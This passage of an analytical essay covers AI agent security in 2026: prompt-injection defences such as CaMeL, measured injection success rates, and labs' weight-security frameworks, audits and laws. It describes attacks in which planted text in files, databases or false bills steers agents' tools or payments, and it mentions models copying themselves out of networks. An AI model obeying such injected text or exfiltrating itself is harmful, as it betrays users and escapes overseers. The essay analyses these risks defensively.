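CaMeL stopped every attack, but the agent finished fewer than half as many tasks as it did with no defence. The test used a weak model, which probably makes this result look worse than it would be with a current one, since the model must write a correct program before the agent has read any of the data. The testers were also comparing CaMeL with their own product. However, *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL and found a similar trade-off. CaMeL blocked every attack with policies on, but its usefulness collapsed, and some attacks succeeded when policies were off.

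One of those successes came from a task in which the user told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. The privileged model wrote a program that would carry out whatever the file asked for, one tool at a time. Following the user's request therefore gave control of the tools to whoever wrote the file.

Agents that work together create another gap. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes an attacker who leaves text in a database. A database agent reads the text and passes it to an email agent, whose privileged model treats it as a trusted request. To prevent this, the labels must travel with the data between agents. This is a more specific version of the trust problem Russell and colleagues raised, because whether the email agent should trust a message depends on where it originally came from as well as which agent delivered it.

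### Measured rates in 2026

Developers publish some of their test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The results below come from several tests, and only rows from the same test are comparable.

| Model | Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, very strong attacks | 4.7 percent | 33.6 percent in 10, 63 percent in 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Using a graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8 percent | 78.6 percent in 200 |
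| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, indirect injection | 0.5 percent | 5.5 percent in 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, indirect injection | 0.2 percent | 2.0 percent in 15 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Gray Swan, indirect injection | – | 16.5 percent in 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Gray Swan, indirect injection | – | 20.0 percent in 15 |

Gray Swan is a company that tests AI systems for safety. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat. The last four rows come from the Opus 5 system card of July 2026, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

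Attack success rates rise with repeated attempts, but more slowly than the formula for independent attempts predicts. At 4.7 percent per attempt, 100 independent attempts would succeed at least once 99 percent of the time, but the measured figure for Opus 4.5 is 63 percent. Some tasks are probably much easier to attack than others. If attacks never worked in four tasks out of ten and worked 8 percent of the time in the other six, the average success rate would be 4.8 percent for one attempt, 34 percent for ten and 60 percent for 100, which is close to what Gray Swan measured. This difference between tasks helps a company whose agents do only the safer kind, but if they do both kinds, an attacker can look for the weak ones.

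The success of attacks also depends heavily on the setting. Opus 4.6, which failed so often with a graphical interface, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted programming environment. Anthropic's safeguards reduced the 78.6 percent success rate with the graphical interface to 57.1 percent. For Opus 4.8, VentureBeat reports that single attacks on programming tasks succeeded 7.03 percent of the time without safeguards and 2.09 percent with them. In the browser, the success rate without safeguards was about 31 percent.

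Gray Swan published newer results in December 2026, in a tracker it funds itself. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.3 percent of cases against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5 percent against Gemini 4 Carbon, with Anthropic's models close behind. Models with openly published weights did much worse. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7 percent for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3 percent for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Gray Swan also develops tests with Nvidia, but the partnership does not appear to have improved Nvidia's score.

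Another tester, PromptArmor, claims in *FrontierBreach* to have successfully attacked leading models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon. Its tests use long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor sells AI security products, so it has a commercial interest in finding failures, but a customer would still want to know about them.

### Whether the model can solve it alone

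OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, and David C agrees. Anthropic gave more reason for optimism in July 2026, when it reported that no attack on Opus 5 had succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios. The Decoder covered this result in *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

Optimists can also point out that people receive orders and information through the same eyes and ears. An accountant who reads a letter demanding payment knows that its author is not the boss. If people can learn to tell orders from information by context, a model might learn to as well, and it could make fewer mistakes than a person. That could be enough, since companies don't demand proof that their employees will never fall for a trick.

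Unlike with the accountant, an attacker can practise on an exact copy of the model. Anyone can try thousands of messages on a public model, or on a downloaded one without its maker knowing, and then use a successful message against every company that runs the same model. An error rate measured on earlier attacks is therefore a poor guide to how often the new message will succeed.

Even if no attack succeeds in a test, the true success rate could be fairly high. If 129 scenarios were a random sample of all browser tasks, the same attacks could still succeed in up to 2.3 percent of those tasks, at 95 percent confidence, because 0.977^129 is about 0.05. Attackers also don't choose tasks at random. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a commissioned test of Claude Code that recorded no successful injections, and a researcher whose targeted attack later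 succeeded in roughly 60 to 80 percent of a small number of tries.

The falling rates of successful attacks are progress, and they matter most for users whose agents have no other protection. But nobody has shown how training can give the kind of guarantee that a parameterised query gives against SQL injection. If an agent must never take a certain action on a stranger's orders, a company has better reason to rely on a rule in ordinary code than on training.

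Those rules can also fail to protect a user who asks an agent to pay whatever bill is in a document. The agent is supposed to take the payee from the document, so a false bill can redirect the payment without breaking any rule about where instructions come from. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that four separate systems of this type, including CaMeL and FIDES, still had failures of this kind, in which the user's own request lets the data determine what happens. A label can show that the account number came from an email, but someone still has to check whether it belongs to the supplier.

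## Judging whether security is good enough

Customers and regulators can rarely look inside a developer's network, so they have to judge its defences from evidence that others collected. The kind of evidence they use has changed since 2015.

### Proof, convenience and tests

Russell and colleagues hoped for proof of security, at least for the software an AI system runs on. A proof holds however well funded the attacker is, but only while its assumptions are true. Contributors to the 2015 research survey hoped that AI builders would adopt containers because they were convenient. Wide adoption would show that containers are convenient, but not that they can contain an AI system.

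Developers now rely more on security levels and tests. A security level specifies which attackers a company wants to stop, so it is only a target until somebody tests the defenses. In a red-team test, people try to break in as attackers would. If they succeed, they have found at least one weakness, but how much a failed attempt shows about the defenses depends on the testers' skill.

Suppose a customer thinks a company is equally likely to have strong or weak security. The red team would get in 60 percent of the time if security is weak and never if it is strong. If the team fails, the chance that security is strong rises from 50 percent to 1/(1 + 0.4), or 71 percent. With a less skilled team, which would get past weak security 20 percent of the time, the chance rises only to 1/(1 + 0.8), or 56 percent.

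Imitating the most dangerous attackers in a test would cost too much. If a test had to match the attacker budgets in RAND's scale, a large developer could afford one for SL4 but could hardly afford one for SL5, at $1 billion. Developers will therefore have to support a claim to have reached SL5 with arguments, tests of single layers and perhaps proofs about small components.

### What each company has promised

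Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) all tie security to what a model can do.

| Company | Ability that triggers protection | Security | Attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help with known chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 or better | Mostly non-state groups, not sophisticated insiders |
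| Anthropic | Replacing the rare experts needed for new weapons of this kind | At least ASL-3; roughly SL4 is a recommendation to the whole industry | As above; SL4 would add most state operations |
| Anthropic | Automating AI research | Ambitious security research and full internal logs; roughly SL4 is again a recommendation | The research is aimed at the best-resourced attackers |
| OpenAI | "High" ability in biology and chemistry, hacking or AI self-improvement | Controls that meet OpenAI's own High standard | Outsiders and insiders, of unstated strength |
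| OpenAI | "Critical" ability in the same areas | No further development until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard | Unspecified |
| Google | Help with severe harm through weapons of mass destruction, hacking or manipulation | Security Level 2+ | Insiders and well-resourced non-state groups |
| Google | Speeding up AI progress substantially | SL3 | Those in RAND's SL3 |
| Google | Automating the work of any of its AI research teams | SL4, if the whole field adopts it | Those in RAND's SL4 |

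Google tightened its rules for misuse in April 2026. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the new version, Level 2+ adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups to RAND's SL2. The additions may include insider-risk teams, background checks and a search of training data for signs of tampering.

Google weighed the danger of theft against the drawbacks of preventing it. It expects the people who would gain most from a model's help with weapons to be poor at stealing models. It accepts that states might want a model that is good at hacking, but argues that defenders can use AI too and that higher security would slow innovation too much. The figures from Anthropic's Project Glasswing weaken this argument, since most of the software flaws it had reported were still unfixed in November.

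OpenAI reached its top threshold, Critical, before publishing rules for it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, had already pointed out that the framework lacked responses to Critical abilities. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. Eleven days later, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. OpenAI confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, and said that Astra required stronger safeguards during development and before release.

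Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists the stricter requirements, including isolated test environments, limits on network access and better protection of the weights. It also describes a temporary slowdown, with a two-week pause in one kind of training. That is less than the halt OpenAI had promised, unless it had settled on a Critical standard by the time work resumed. The list doesn't specify which attackers the measures should stop, so it can't be compared with a RAND level. In November OpenAI released a second model with a Critical rating, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

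The changelog of the current policy shows that Anthropic has loosened its promises several times. In October 2024 it removed protection against distillation from ASL-2, the standard below ASL-3. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in the version that took effect on 14 May 2025, still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection, but it no longer required ASL-3 to stop sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger at this level came from users getting round its safeguards. That may be right, but Anthropic invited suspicion by narrowing the standard just before it had to meet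 it.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. It dropped its commitment to pause and turned SL4 into an industry-wide recommendation, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. The change did not lower any existing protection. Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, developers with weaker protection would set the pace. It now promises to delay highly capable models while it has a clear lead, or when all its competitors have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. It may pause in other cases but has not promised to.

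In return, Anthropic promised to disclose more. It has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and grade itself against a public list of goals.

OpenAI and Google also take competitors into account. Google can accept less than its recommended level if its security matches what others apply to similar models, and OpenAI considers which other systems are on the market. These comparisons make sense when a thief could download an equally dangerous model instead. But if every company measures itself against the others, all of them can stay at SL2 and call their security adequate. Anthropic partly guards against this by requiring its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, to approve any Risk Report that relies heavily on such comparisons.

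### What outsiders have checked

None of the three frameworks cites outside confirmation that a company has reached a particular RAND level, so for now the levels are companies' descriptions of their own security. It is also hard to see who could confirm them. Google quotes RAND's warning that its benchmarks are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and it follows the goals of each level rather than RAND's list of measures, which leaves an auditor with no fixed list to check.

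Outside auditors do check some ordinary security measures. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with California's law and the EU's code of practice, mentions ISO 27001 certification and SOC 2 Type II audits. For ISO 27001, an auditor checks that a company has a working system for finding and managing security risks. For SOC 2 Type II, an auditor tests over several months whether the company's controls work as it described them. Neither is designed to test whether a foreign intelligence agency could steal a model.

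Audits also rely on samples, so they can miss failures, even though a thief needs only one. If 5 percent of requests to copy weights went through without a second signature, an auditor who examined 25 requests at random would have a 28 percent chance (0.95^25) of finding nothing wrong.

Anthropic promises a roughly annual outside review of whether it followed its main procedures, but not of whether they worked. It must get an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version omits so much that readers can't judge the conclusions. The Trust can also ask for a review at any time. These reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they see almost the full report and publish their comments. But they assess the company's evidence and reasoning, so they could approve a well-argued report without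 anyone testing the network.

Anthropic acknowledges that there are no well-established organisations or procedures for such reviews. The automated-research threshold is also hard to apply. One way to cross it is for progress to double for reasons that plausibly include AI's own contribution. Anthropic revised the wording in July because the threshold had proved difficult to define. The company decides for itself when it has crossed the threshold, as OpenAI and Google do with theirs.

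Independent ratings don't show whether a company's security is good enough. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The reviewers worked largely from public documents and the companies' answers to a survey, so the grades reflect policies and openness more than how well the companies could keep an intruder out. The most detailed outside evidence on containment in 2026 came from METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, which was carried out after the defences had failed.

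### Legal duties

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to adequately protect the models and their physical infrastructure against attack. The code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how a developer can comply. A signatory sets a security goal that names the attackers it intends to stop, including insiders and outside groups that do not work for a state. It then protects its unreleased weights, restricts the interfaces that can reach them and tests its defences.

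The code treats a model that copies itself out of the network as an insider threat, which brings the 2015 idea of attacks from "within" into European regulation. OpenAI therefore lists sandboxes and restricted outgoing connections under insider threats, alongside staff screening. The code also exempts a model from the security measures if the weights of a more capable model have already been published.

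Developers can choose whether to sign the code, but the duty in the Act applies either way. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The European Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and issued information requests that month. A request doesn't mean the Commission has found anything wrong. The Commission can also evaluate models and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Because a false answer to an information request can lead to a fine, the answers are better evidence than a developer's blog post.

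California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. These larger developers must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against theft or tampering by outsiders and staff. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law doesn't set a minimum level of security or require an outside audit, so a company could comply by publishing and following a modest plan.

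SB 53 also requires companies to report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. But a theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. If a thief copied a model and used it to catch up with its developer, that rule would not require the developer to report the theft.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It follows California's approach but requires faster reports, within 72 hours, and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual audits from 2028. The value of those audits will depend on whether auditors can test systems or only read documents about them.

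### The voluntary steps of September 2026

On 12 September Dario Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, and committed Anthropic to doing this. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator could watch how staff handle an alarm and see tests that the company would rather not publish. The evaluators' evidence will be independent only if they can choose what to look at, publish without the company's consent, and keep their jobs after reporting problems.

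On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. It has no legal force. A few days later, according to Gizmodo, President Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". Clayton can press the companies to comply with the accord, but it gives him no penalty to impose for breaking it.

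OpenAI has since published a fuller account of its practice, *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November. It describes keeping models in sandboxes during research, monitoring them when OpenAI's own staff use them, and responding to incidents and disclosing them. This gives auditors specific promises to check, but it is still the company's own account.

### Questions to put to a developer

Readers can ask for better evidence without having access to a data centre. The table has one question for each job in securing an AI system.

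| Job | Question | Answer that would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the threat model | Which attackers do you not try to stop? | A dated, public list, with the reason for each exclusion and a record of changes |
| Hardening software | How long do serious flaws stay open on machines that can reach the weights? | The typical and the longest repair times, from scans by an outside firm |
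| Protecting weights | How long would it take to copy the useful part of your best model, using every route at once? | The result of a trial in which outsiders tried to remove a dummy file of that size, and the time before an alarm |
| Guarding against insiders | Can any one person, including the chief executive, copy the weights or edit the logs? | An outside tester who had a senior engineer's access tried both and failed |
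| Confining agents | How often has an agent reached something it should not have? | The number of cases, the number of runs and how long each case took to discover |
| Resisting prompt injection | What could your agent do if a stranger's text fooled it completely? | A list of the actions that ordinary code blocks, and attack rates after many adaptive attempts |

"We have had no incidents" is a poor answer to any of these questions, because a company with no way to detect incidents could truthfully say the same. A company that reports three escapes in ten million runs, all found within an hour, gives more reason for confidence. For answers that must stay confidential, the developer can name the outsider who saw them and let that person confirm the conclusion.

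### Box-ticking and help for attackers

One of security staff's two main objections to published levels is that people work towards whatever an auditor counts. A company could cap outgoing data on each of 20 systems and pass 20 checks, but an intruder who combined the systems would still get the weights out in a few days. Partly for this reason, Anthropic found lists of required controls too rigid and dropped them for future models. It now prefers to ask what argument a developer should be able to make about its security, and which attackers that argument should cover.

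Asking a company for a strong argument that its security is good enough, instead of giving it a list of controls, avoids some box-ticking but makes it harder to catch a company that has fallen short. An outsider can check whether two people approved a copy of the weights more easily than whether an argument is "strong". Anthropic admits that companies may differ widely over what counts as a good risk assessment. A better arrangement would set the required result, such as the number of days a theft must take, and let the company choose how to achieve it. An auditor could then test the result without a list of controls.

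The other objection is that publishing a level helps attackers choose a target. If one company announces SL2 and its competitor SL3, a criminal group learns that the first is probably easier to attack. Cryptographers usually answer that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. That principle works well for ciphers but less well for companies, which also depend on attackers not knowing which alarms exist or who is on duty.

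A capable intelligence agency could probably find out how good a developer's security is by recruiting an employee or testing the defences. Secrecy mainly keeps customers, legislators and honest competitors uninformed, and it protects a careless company from embarrassment as well as attack. A developer can publish the class of attacker it aims to stop and the results of its tests, and show only its auditor the network layout and the location of the alarms.

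The public then has to trust the auditor, who may depend on the developer for future work. Before the 2008 financial crisis, rating agencies gave top grades to bad mortgage securities while the issuers were paying the agencies. Anthropic's rules exclude reviewers whose success depends entirely on AI companies continuing to hire them. But few people know how to attack an AI data centre, and many of them have worked for AI companies or hope to. The auditor's files also become worth stealing, because they describe several developers' weaknesses in one place.
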